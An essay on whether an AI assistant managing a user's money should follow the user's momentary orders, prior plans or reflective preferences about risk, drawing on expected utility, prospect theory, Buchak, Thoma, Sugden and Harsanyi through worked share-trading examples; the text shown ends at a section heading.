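# Should an AI assistant follow a user's momentary or reflective risk preferences?

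## The question and what a risk attitude is

An AI assistant that spends money, books travel or manages savings for someone takes risks on that person's behalf. It needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and the obvious one is the user's own willingness to take risks. That willingness can change within hours, after a win, a loss or a fright, so a user may give an instruction in the morning and want the opposite by the afternoon.

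Suppose a user puts $10,000 into a company's shares and tells an assistant to sell if the price falls 10%. When it does, the user is upset and orders the assistant to cancel the sale and double the stake by buying another $9,000 of shares. No news came with the fall, and the user's opinion of the company is the same. (Otherwise the new order might reflect new information, which the assistant should take into account.) The user is now willing to take more risk. Should the assistant sell or buy?

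Personal agents made this question practical in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, books, buys and negotiates, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). These products already take into account both what the user decided earlier and what the user wants now. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a standing assignment in which a Dot watches the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal if the price goes up. In that case the agent carries out the user's earlier decision. For purchases, US subscribers give their approval through ChatGPT Wallet, so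 the final decision depends on what they want at that moment. The reported uses are household tasks rather than share trading, but the same conflict can arise over a non-refundable flight.

### Three accounts of risk aversion

A risk attitude is how much average return a person will give up to avoid, or to obtain, a spread of possible outcomes. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average for more certainty, a risk-seeking person will accept a lower average for a chance at a better outcome, and a risk-neutral person considers only the average. Risk attitudes are separate from values and beliefs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two diners who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one and put the chance of getting a table there at 50%, yet one tries for the table and the other books the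 dull restaurant.

Why would anyone accept a lower average? The oldest explanation lies in the value of money. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person, rises with money along a curve that flattens out. The person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

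EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Suppose a person with the utility function u(x) = √x faces a coin flip between $100 and nothing. The average prize is $50. The expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is also the utility of a sure $25, since √25 = 5. This person would therefore give up as much as $25 of the average prize to avoid the risk.

A curve that explains caution over large sums does not easily explain caution over small ones. Someone with $100,000 and the same square-root curve over total wealth would pay only about two and a half cents to avoid a coin flip to win or lose $100. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem about this kind of mismatch in 2000, and Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes it as strong evidence that curved utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

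The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky looked elsewhere. People, argued Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, attach value to gains and losses and not to their final wealth. They count from a reference point, usually what they have now but sometimes what they paid or expected, and they show loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more with them than a gain of the same size. The value of a gamble is then

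V = w(p₁)·v(x₁) + … + w(pₙ)·v(xₙ)

where v is the value of a gain or loss and w is the weight the person gives to a probability, which need not equal the probability itself. In the simplest version w leaves probabilities alone, gains count at face value, and losses count λ times over. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and arrived at a mean of 1.955. With that figure, a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 has a value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 1.955 × 100 = −22.75, although its average is a gain of $25. The person turns it down, and would go on turning it down until the prize passed $195.50. (The mean is a poor guide to any one user, of course.)

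Prospect theory's treatment of losses bears directly on the upset investor. The value curve usually bends the other way for losses, so the first $1,000 lost hurts more than the second. People may therefore gamble to escape a loss even if they would not gamble for a gain. In one experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, subjects were indifferent between losing 100 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 200, even though the gamble loses 160 on average.

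In the share example, suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall by about 5.6% over the next month, so that a doubled holding of $18,000 gains or loses $1,000. If the user still counts from the original $10,000, selling means a certain loss of $1,000, while doubling leads to either no loss or a loss of $2,000. Suppose also that the pleasure of a gain and the pain of a loss grow with the square root of the amount. Selling then scores −31.6λ and doubling scores half of −44.7λ, or −22.4λ, so doubling scores higher for any positive λ. But if the user has accepted the loss and counts from $9,000, selling scores 0 and doubling, with λ at 1.955, scores 0.5 × 31.6 − 0.5 × 1.955 × 31.6 = −15.1, so selling scores higher. The odds and the user's dislike of losses are the same in both calculations, so the different result comes only from the change in reference point.

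A third account comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks that people can agree on the odds, value every outcome alike, and still reasonably differ over how much the worst case should count. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, calls the theory risk-weighted expected utility. It ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, starts from the worst one, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement on it. A risk function r sets how much weight the chance of an improvement receives:

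REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

A coin flip that adds 10 units of utility or subtracts 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. In Buchak's order, the sum is −1 for certain plus a 0.5 chance of 11 more, which is also 4.5. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of doing better gets a weight of only 0.25, so the flip is worth −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75, and someone with this r would rather have a sure 2. If r(p) = p, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = √p, chances of doing better get more weight and the person is risk-inclined.

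Buchak's own example is a choice between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7), for an expected utility of 4.01, so a risk-neutral person slightly prefers it. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 3.10 and the job is clearly better. If r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88 and is the better choice.

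Weighting probabilities has the clearest advantage over the curved-utility account when each additional unit of a good is worth as much as the last. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Johanna Thoma describes a patient who values every remaining year of life equally and must choose between losing two years for certain and a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, slightly less than the sure loss. Many people would still be drawn to the sure loss, but a curved utility function can represent that only if it no longer simply measures how much the patient values the years. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42, which is worse than −2, even though each year still has equal value.

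Buchak intends the theory as an account of rational choice, so it conflicts with the orthodox view that a rational person maximises expected utility. If Buchak is right, several risk attitudes are rational, and an assistant cannot work out which one to use from the user's goals and the odds alone.

The accounts also explain the upset investor's order to double differently. If the share is an even bet, selling is the better choice under a flattening utility curve, both before and after the loss. The same is true under r(p) = p². With utility equal to dollars, doubling is worth −1,000 + 0.25 × 2,000 = −500, while selling is worth 0. On either of these accounts, the order to double means that the user's utility curve or risk function has changed, or that the user has made a mistake. Prospect theory can explain the order without such a change if the user's reference point has stayed at $10,000.

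### How to measure a risk attitude

Economists often measure risk attitudes with a price list, a menu of paired gambles that Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, made standard. Each of its ten rows offers a safe option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row the chance of the higher prize is 10% for both options. It goes up by ten points a row, until in the last row B is simply a certain $3.85. Everyone should have switched from A to B by then, and what matters is where. The middle rows look like this:

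| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average of A | Average of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | −$0.85 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | −$1.18 |

A risk-neutral person takes A four times and then switches. Somebody who takes A six times gives up 18 cents of average return in row 5 and 51 cents in row 6 for a narrower spread, and that sacrifice is the risk attitude in the sense defined above. Holt and Laury translate the switch point into a curve of the form u(x) = x^(1−a), where x is the prize, a = 0 means risk neutrality and a higher a means more caution. Four safe choices imply an a between −0.15 and 0.15, and six imply an a between 0.41 and 0.68, which includes the square-root curve (a = 0.5).

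About two thirds of the 212 subjects made more than four safe choices at these stakes. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by twenty. With the larger prizes, 56% of subjects showed risk aversion when the money was imaginary, compared with 81% when it was real cash. Subjects who saw both versions always took the imaginary one first, but a comparison with sessions that used only one version showed no sign that the order had distorted the result.

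An assistant that asks a new user a few hypothetical questions about gambles may therefore overestimate the user's willingness to take risks. The list also covers only choices among small gains, made in ordinary circumstances, whereas the investor placed the order after losing $1,000. Whether people's choices in these two situations are correlated is an empirical question. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a later review in which Holt and Laury found no consistent pattern in experiments on risk-taking over losses.

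### Three preferences in one user

The investor's momentary preference is what they choose or ask for now, in whatever state they are in, which here is to cancel the sale and double the stake. Their prior plan is what they decided in advance to do if certain gains or losses came, which was to sell at 10% down. Their reflective preference is what they would choose after calm deliberation, free of reasoning errors.

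The user's order and plan are on record, but their reflective preference is not, and it may differ from the plan even though the plan came first and sounds prudent. With a clear head, the user might decide that 10% was an arbitrary figure, that ordinary price swings will reach it every few months, and that it is sensible to hold the $9,000 and add nothing. They would then be rejecting both the plan and the order. The plan was itself a momentary preference when the user made it, perhaps while nervous after reading a newspaper story about a crash.

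Reflection does not always favour caution. In the reverse case, a second user plans to hold the share for ten years through any fall, but takes fright at the first bad week and orders the assistant to sell everything. Here the momentary preference is more cautious than the plan. A rule that told assistants to follow the safer instruction would uphold the first user's plan but override the second's. Such a rule would be based on its writer's preference for safety rather than on the user's considered wishes.

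### Deciding for somebody else

Human proxies have the same problem, and Thoma sorts the possible answers into three. A *deferential* decision-maker adopts the risk attitude of the person they act for, or their best guess at it after reasonable efforts to find out. On a *permissive* view, they may use any rationally permissible attitude, including their own. On a *required* view, everyone must use the same attitude when choosing for others, regardless of how they or the other person feel about risk. That attitude might be risk neutrality, or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The permissive view has an odd consequence for an AI assistant, because the assistant's own attitude is in practice likely to be one that the developer chose.

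Thoma finds no agreement on which view is right, and human practice does little to settle the question. A meta-analysis that Thoma cites found that the decisions people make for others bear little relation to what they predict those others would decide. Thoma thinks the answer depends largely on what sort of thing a risk attitude is. Suppose the patient in the earlier example would have taken the sure loss of two years, but a doctor chose the gamble and the patient lost nothing. If a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing other things, such as years of life or money, the patient has not been deprived of anything, because they got all they wanted by a route they would not have taken. The argument for deference is then weaker, though perhaps not gone. But some people care about the risk itself, and hate having their savings or their life depend on a gamble, however it ends. A patient like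 that has been deprived of something, and the usual reasons for respecting a person's values extend to their attitude to risk. Thoma also mentions a proposal by Murray and Buchak that risk attitudes resemble plans or resolutions, ways in which a person has decided to weigh good and bad chances, but doubts whether the pressure to stick to one's own resolutions applies to anybody else.

A rule of deference does not settle what the assistant should do about the share, though it seems natural, especially for an assistant that acts as its user's representative. Thoma concentrates on people whose risk attitude the decision-maker already knows, but the investor has shown two. Deferring to the order means buying, deferring to the plan means selling, and deferring to the reflective preference means first finding out what it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a client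 dislikes both short-term swings and the thought of a small pension. Safe deposits suit the first attitude but work against the second, so an adviser who wants to defer must still choose which attitude to defer to. Deferring to the user could mean following the present choice, the reflective preference, or the prior plan. Only the fourth possible standard, one from outside the user, is a required view in Thoma's sense.

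Clatterbuck and colleagues also divide preferences by the kind of evidence for them. Stated preferences are what users report, whether or not they were asked. Revealed preferences are the ones that best explain what users actually do. Deep preferences are those that would best satisfy the user's deep values and commitments. This division is separate from the one between momentary and reflective preferences. The investor stated both the plan and the order, so a policy of following stated preferences doesn't settle which to follow. Revealed preferences might settle it if, say, the investor has cancelled every previous stop order and bought more each time, but that record is equally good evidence of a settled taste for risk and of a habit the investor regrets.

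Deep preferences come closest to reflective ones, but the two can differ, since a person may deliberate calmly and still choose something that serves their deepest values badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues allow that aligning an assistant to deep preferences might be ideal, but set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit. They add that where a user's deep preferences depart from what the user says and does, developers should impose constraints that do not come from user input. This simplification is reasonable for a project about calibrating assistants with data, but it means that their methods fit an assistant to its user based on what the investor says and does, without trying to establish what the investor would want on reflection.

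## The case for following the user's present choice

The simplest rule for an assistant is to make sure the user understands an order and then carry it out. Under this rule the upset investor gets the extra $9,000 of shares. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. People have authority over their own affairs, including the risks they take with their own money.
2. That authority belongs to the person who exists now, and not to who they were last month or might be after a night's sleep.
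3. Nobody has shown that a truer preference lies beneath the present one.
4. An assistant should therefore correct any factual mistakes behind an order and then obey it.

Most welfare economists accept something like the first premise. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes two kinds of reason for deferring to people's own view of their interests. One is that their attitudes determine what is good for them, or are at least the best evidence of it. The other is respect for their autonomy, which applies even when they are wrong about this. If respect is the reason, the investor may be entitled to double the stake even if doing so is unwise.

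In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, the economist Robert Sugden compares the consumer to a monarch: "she expresses her will, and her subjects obey". She does not report a preference to an observer who then decides how much weight to give it. Sugden is writing about markets and public policy, but the comparison applies at least as well to a personal assistant and its user.

Sugden also supports the second premise. Sugden describes someone with changing preferences as a single continuing person, whereas economists often model them as a series of competing selves. This person regards whatever preferences they later act on as their own, even preferences they cannot predict and would not like today. Such a person leaves themselves free to make future decisions when they arise. On this view, the sell order was the investor's own decision, and the same investor remains free to reverse it.

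But the investor may have placed the order because they expected to be upset and wanted protection from themselves. Sugden replies that people with inconsistent preferences rarely want to be bound. The evidence for this is thin. Sugden later concedes, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, that his scepticism about how often people recognise their own self-control problems was "perhaps too casual".

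### The inner rational agent

The third premise is the most disputed. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this preference purification. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker published a detailed method in 2001. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. Their method fits a version of prospect theory to the answers and keeps the utility curve. It then sets λ, the extra weight on losses, to 1 and replaces the patient's decision weights with the actual probabilities, which leaves an ordinary expected-utility model. If the investor's utility curve flattens, every even bet is worse than no bet under the corrected model, so an assistant using it would sell.

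Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method depends on an implausible picture of the mind. It assumes that each person contains a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that a faulty psychological shell distorts those preferences before the person acts. No psychological theory describes how this inner agent reasons. Psychologists have to explain consistent choices as well as inconsistent ones, and they can explain both without assuming an inner agent.

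Inconsistency alone does not show which choice is the mistake. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues recount, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this difference whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

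Even a perfect reasoner might not settle on one value, though a defender of purification might argue otherwise. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how each food affects health and pleasure, but those facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he still feels drawn to the food at the front and breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can depend on the display, as Joe's do. Likewise, if the investor were a perfect reasoner, they might know the odds exactly and still be drawn to the chance of getting back to $10,000.

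Another suggestion is that the inner agent is the slow, deliberate part of the mind and the shell is the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate reasoning evolved later and seems mainly to assist the automatic processes, so we cannot simply assume that it can rank every option on its own.

They also discuss the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle about risk. In one choice, you can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, you can have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people prefer the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second, which is inconsistent with expected utility theory. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, initially had the same preferences. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered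 tickets, decided that his second preference was an error, and switched to the 11% chance. But switching to the gamble in the first choice instead would have restored consistency just as well.

Thoma (2026) argues more generally in *The precision fallacy* that even if rationality requires consistent preferences, it may not determine which consistent preferences a person should adopt, and that often no psychological fact about the person determines this either. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification without assuming an inner agent, by appealing to the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. Thoma's argument limits this defence too. Even if the investor's plan and order do not fit together, an assistant cannot tell from that alone which one to discard.

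The investor's reference point raises the same difficulty. Suppose you win a competition and can take €100 or a coin flip between €250 and nothing. You can see both prizes as gains, or think of the €100 as already yours and the flip as a risk of losing it. The flip usually looks better when you see both as gains. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) calls it a category mistake to ask which way of seeing the choice is correct. If that is right, an investor who counts from the original $10,000 is no more mistaken than one who counts from the present $9,000, although the first wants to double and the second wants to sell.

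People can still make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes one if it pays more than it needs to for the same gas, because the tariffs can be ranked by price and everyone prefers to pay less. An assistant could likewise route the investor's order through the cheaper of two brokers, but no comparable ranking shows whether the investor should place the order.

### Opportunity instead of preference

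If people have no consistent preferences, economists need another way to say what is in a person's interest. Sugden's answer, first set out in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), is that having more options is in people's interest because it lets them satisfy whatever preferences they have when they choose. He compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. You do not need to know whether at seventy you will want to take a cruise or leave money to a home for stray dogs. A larger pension is better because it will let you do more of whatever you then want. Sugden points out that a financial adviser can tell you this without judging what matters in your life.

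An assistant that refused to double the stake would take an option away from the investor. The criterion therefore supports obeying the investor, since that leaves the choice with them. However, it cannot show that doubling is better for the investor than selling. As Thoma notes, it ranks only sets of options, and only when one set contains everything in the other and more.

### Deference without an inner agent

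Thoma accepts much of this critique but thinks economists can still compare outcomes for a person. If purified preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only what the person would want in other circumstances, it is unclear why they should count as that person's view. Thoma avoids both problems by starting from people's desires about features of the options, such as how tasty, healthy or cheap a snack is. People form a preference by weighing these desires when they have to choose, and they can weigh them badly by their own standards.

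Thoma combines this idea with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. An observer first sets aside any choice that clearly rests on a misunderstanding of the options. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may avoid mince pies because they think the pies contain meat. A choice counts as a mistake only if it conflicts with information the person has and the person would otherwise have chosen differently. Among the remaining choices, one option is better for the person than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. If they sometimes choose chocolate over bananas and sometimes bananas over chocolate, with no misunderstanding, it is indeterminate which is better for them.

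The investor planned to sell and then ordered the assistant to buy, both times with the same opinion of the company. Thoma's approach leaves it indeterminate whether selling or buying is better for the investor. The assistant therefore could not override the order on the ground that it harms the investor, but it would also have no reason to prefer the order to the plan. Only the second premise, that authority belongs to the present person, gives it a reason to follow the order. Even if the investor had declined to add to a falling share on fifty earlier occasions, today's order would make the ranking indeterminate unless someone could show that the order rested on a misunderstanding, and Thoma wants the standard of proof for that to be high.

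Sugden doubts that desires are a firmer starting point than preferences, because what matters to people may also change with what they are paying attention to. Getting back to $10,000 may matter a great deal to the investor today and very little next week. Thoma ends by asking why, if respect requires us to defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it should allow us to correct them when they choose the wrong means to their own ends. This doubt also favours following the present choice.

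### Judging by the attitudes people display

The economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross also reject holding everyone to expected utility theory, but they do not treat each choice as its own justification. *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures* describes their experiment for a South African investment firm. Subjects first chose between lotteries, and their choices showed whether each subject maximised expected utility or weighted probabilities in a way similar to Buchak's theory. They then divided 65 rand among several investment funds. Harrison and Ross used each subject's own risk attitude to find the best available portfolio, and measured how much worse the subject's actual portfolio was by the same standard.

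On average, subjects put less into shares than the risk attitudes they had displayed would warrant. Those who saw information about the funds' past performance had a lower average loss in all 500 simulations that Harrison and Ross ran to allow for uncertainty about risk attitudes, and the difference was statistically significant in 392. This supports the "inform" half of the rule, since better information brought people's choices closer to their own risk attitudes without anyone overruling them.

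The other half gets less support. Harrison and Ross point out that if every purchase proves that the buyer is better off, nobody can buy a bad insurance policy. They therefore accept that a single choice can be a mistake when it conflicts with the risk attitude shown in the person's other choices. If the investor's lottery choices were cautious, the order to double could be such a mistake. A defender of the present choice can reply that the investor made those lottery choices when calm. Harrison and Ross acknowledge that the method assumes risk attitudes are stable across settings. That assumption is least secure just after a loss.

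### Feelings, and risk as part of what people want

Although the investor's distress is an obvious reason to distrust the order, *Risk as Feelings* (2001), by George Loewenstein and colleagues, argued that emotions such as fear and worry affect risky choices directly, and that people may choose badly without them. The paper drew on a card game played by patients whose brain damage had dulled their emotional reactions. After a heavy loss, the patients returned sooner than other players to the decks that paid well but carried ruinous losses. Fear may therefore alert a user to a danger that they cannot put into words. But the paper also emphasised that feelings respond strongly to how vivid or close a danger is and only weakly to its probability. This is a difficulty for the present-choice view, because a feeling can be a reason to look again at a risk but is not always a good measure of it.

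People can also let how they feel now affect a choice about later. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a chocolate bar, for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time the snack would arrive. Their hunger was a poor guide to how they would feel in a week. Infante and colleagues agree that this pattern seems irrational, but argue that it doesn't show which snack was the right choice.

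Another defence is that the risk may be part of what the user wants. Just as some people hate having their savings depend on a gamble, an investor may enjoy taking one, or care about not giving up while there is a chance to recover their losses. Thoma calls an attitude to risk "pure" when it explains a choice that the value of the money doesn't explain.

According to Thoma, a preference depends on context only if the person regards the difference in context as irrelevant. A diner may be paying partly for a restaurant's decor, so choosing differently in a prettier room need not be inconsistent. Similarly, an investor who cares about not ending with a loss does not see selling shares for $9,000 after buying them for $10,000 as equivalent to simply having $9,000. One objection is that any mistake could be excused by redescribing the options in this way. A defender would leave the description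 to the user, who can say whether recovering the loss matters to them or only seemed to.

### Misinformation and emotion

The view depends on a distinction between correcting what users believe and overruling how they feel. Sugden accepts correcting mistaken beliefs, and uses an example from Bernheim. Norma prefers apples to pears but chooses a box of pears because she misremembers it as holding bananas, so it is fair to say that the box of apples would have been better for her. Sugden adds that a policy should correct people's errors only if those people themselves accept that they are liable to make them. For example, most of us would admit that we do not read all the small print in an insurance contract, so we might welcome a regulator that made the important clauses stand out.

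In practice, the assistant would state the relevant facts and see whether the user changes the order. If the investor thinks that a fall makes a rise more likely, the assistant should explain that, in this example, it does not. If the investor is upset but has the facts right, the assistant has nothing to correct. A critic will say that upset people cannot see that their feelings are misleading them. Defenders reply that users who do see it can withdraw the order, and that for those who don't, the assistant would have only the developer's judgement to rely on.

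Strong emotion can blur this distinction by stopping people from taking in what they are told. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice made when someone could not attend to or process the relevant information, whatever the cause. A defender of following the present choice can accept this and have the assistant check that the user has understood, for instance by asking them to confirm the amount at risk. But the user's emotion would then matter only if it impaired their understanding.

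### Four test cases

In the opening case, the assistant would remind the investor of the plan to sell and explain that doubling is an even bet to gain or lose $1,000. If the investor still wanted to buy, the assistant would buy.

The assistant would treat panic selling the same way. When the frightened second user asks to sell shares they had planned to hold for ten years, the assistant would mention the plan, the costs of selling and the absence of news, and then sell. Critics object that the fear will pass and the user will regret the sale. But the South African firm told Harrison and Ross that most customers who sold their funds early did not attribute this to their own error. This is weak evidence against the objection, because it is second-hand and some of those customers were disappointed with the provider or adviser instead. Defenders can also point out that the firm had a financial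 interest in keeping its customers invested, so its view of early selling was not neutral.

The gambler chasing losses is a harder case. Suppose someone has lost $600 at roulette and asks the assistant to transfer another $600 for a bet on red. On a wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them red, the bet wins 48.6% of the time and loses about $16 on average. Under the square-root value curve from the investor example, with outcomes measured from the person's position before the losses, stopping scores −24.5λ and betting scores −17.8λ, so the urge to continue can be strong even though the odds are unfavorable. The assistant would explain that a run of losses does not make red more likely, state the average loss, and then make the transfer.

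Many people would object that a compulsive gambler is not exercising authority over anything, and the defenders make an exception for such cases. Infante and colleagues allow that a model of two conflicting systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Sugden accepts that some people want others to enforce limits on them, for example to help them resist impulses to consume harmful and addictive products. If the gambler has asked the assistant to block transfers after a loss, a defender could accept the block. But then an earlier decision overrides a present one, and the investor could argue that the sell order was the same kind of protection. Whether the exception applies then depends on why the user made the earlier decision, which the assistant may not know.

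A user who tells the assistant to buy, then sell, then buy again within an hour presents a different problem, because each order counts equally as the present choice. Obeying all three leaves the user with the same shares as obeying only the first. If each $9,000 trade costs 0.2%, or $18, the user pays an extra $36 and gains nothing. Thoma argues that switching back and forth between options that a person's desires do not rank is harmless as long as the switching costs nothing. Here it costs money, and the user's wish to keep their money is enough to make the waste a mistake.

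Sugden's criterion does not rule out this waste. In his model, an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers satisfies the criterion. Profiting from inconsistency may be acceptable between strangers in a market, but an assistant works for the user. A defender of following the present choice could have the assistant report the cost after the second order and offer to wait until the user has decided. If the user declined to wait, the assistant would have to place the third trade.

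## The case for following what the user would want on reflection

When an assistant places the user's third trade of the hour, it follows the order but wastes the user's money, as the user would realize after a minute's thought. Since at least Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, philosophers and economists have used examples of simpler mistakes to argue that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they thought clearly and had the facts right, rather than on what they want now. An assistant built on this idea would treat an order as evidence of the user's reflective preference, and would follow that preference if it conflicted with the order.

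### Wants that survive correction

Like many defenders of following momentary preferences, the economist John Harsanyi assumes in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for them. He thinks that when we say someone wants something that is bad for them, we can only mean that it conflicts with what they prefer at a deeper level.

His second premise is that some wants deserve less weight. Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behavior, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". A manifest preference may rest on a false belief, careless logic or a strong emotion that temporarily hinders rational choice. The upset investor's preference may rest on such an emotion.

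In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The investor might vividly remind themselves several times that the share is as likely to fall as to rise and that its price does not depend on what they paid. If the desire to win back the $1,000 then faded, it would fail Brandt's test.

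The third premise is that a person's corrected preference is still their own. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medication B because he wrongly believes it is the best one. He would ask for medication A if he knew the medical facts. A doctor who persuades him to take A leaves his goal of getting well unchanged.

Suppose we add that whoever acts for a person should follow that person's corrected wants over their stated ones when the two conflict. Then the assistant should not double the stake merely because the investor ordered it. It should work out what the investor would choose if calm and right about the odds. The investor might still choose to double. If the investor has another $9,000 in cash and needs $19,000 next month for the deposit on a flat, doubling gives an even chance of reaching that sum, while selling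 gives no chance.

The added premise is the weakest part of the argument. A theory of what is good for someone does not by itself permit others to override that person's instructions, and Sugden's monarch may be wrong and still expect obedience. Defenders can answer that people use an assistant to get what they want, and would be annoyed later if it had taken a confused order literally. That answer is convincing for Ron, who has a fact wrong, but less so for the investor, who may know all the facts and still want to buy.

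Harsanyi's discussion of drug addiction is closer to the investor's case, because the addict can know the facts too. Suppose an addict decides after careful reflection to quit, then gives in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi takes the considered decision as the real preference, at least if the addict seems serious, for instance because he seeks medical help. If the addict decides after equally careful thought that quitting would leave him worse off, Harsanyi accepts that as well. The earlier decision to quit matters as evidence of what the addict wants on reflection, so it would count for little if he had made it carelessly. Harsanyi also discounts preferences that people talk themselves into because they seem fashionable. A user who claims a large appetite for risk because colleagues admire it might be an example.

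Correcting errors is different from discarding preferences for their content. Goodin (2010) points out in *Laundering preferences* that if only satisfaction counts, there is no basis for distinguishing feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his measure of social welfare, even when they are a person's true preferences. Railton (1986) allows in *Moral Realism* that some people may need unappetising things to flourish, and he would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they are good for the person. A taste for risking one's own money is not malicious, so neither Harsanyi's approach nor Railton's gives an assistant a reason to ignore it.

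### Full information leaves no risk

Theories of this kind often idealise the person by giving them full information, which causes a special problem for risk attitudes because full information removes the risk. If the investor's ideal self knew next month's share price, it would double the holding before a rise or sell before a fall, and neither choice would be a gamble.

With full information, every probability is either 0 or 1. Buchak's risk function leaves those two values unchanged, since r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, so the value of an option is just the utility of the outcome that will occur. The same is true of the other two accounts of risk aversion, expected utility and prospect theory. If more money is always better, the boldest and the most timid investor will then make the same choice, and we can't infer anything about their attitudes to risk from it.

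The all-knowing self's choice can also be a poor guide for someone who does not know the future. Keeping the $9,000 of shares and adding nothing is a sensible compromise, but the all-knowing self would never choose it, because doubling is better if the price rises and selling is better if it falls. That self also wouldn't insure a house that was not going to burn down, or spread savings over several funds when it knew which would do best. An assistant could instead average what the all-knowing self would gain or lose in each possible future, weighted by probability. But choosing by that average is risk-neutral, so the assistant would be assuming a risk attitude instead of discovering the user's.

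In Railton's version, the ideal self may still face some risk, even though it knows the laws of nature and everything about the person's constitution, circumstances and history. Railton notes that someone ideally informed about the physics of a uranium sample might still give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth, because the process is random. But much of the uncertainty about share prices comes from facts that somebody already knows, such as a company's unpublished sales figures. The ideal self would know these facts and might put the chance of a rise at 97% when the user's best available estimate is 50%. Its choice at 97% is therefore a poor guide to what the user should do at 50%.

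Harsanyi avoids this difficulty in his later paper. He writes that nobody can really predict the future, so reasonable expectations consist of a list of likely scenarios with probabilities based on the best information available. An assistant can similarly idealise the user as someone who is calm, reasons soundly and has the probabilities right, but does not know how the bet will end. The philosopher Connie Rosati describes similar "ordinary optimal conditions", which Norlin (1995) summarises as freedom from emotional distress and awareness of the available information.

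### Whether calm reflection settles on one attitude

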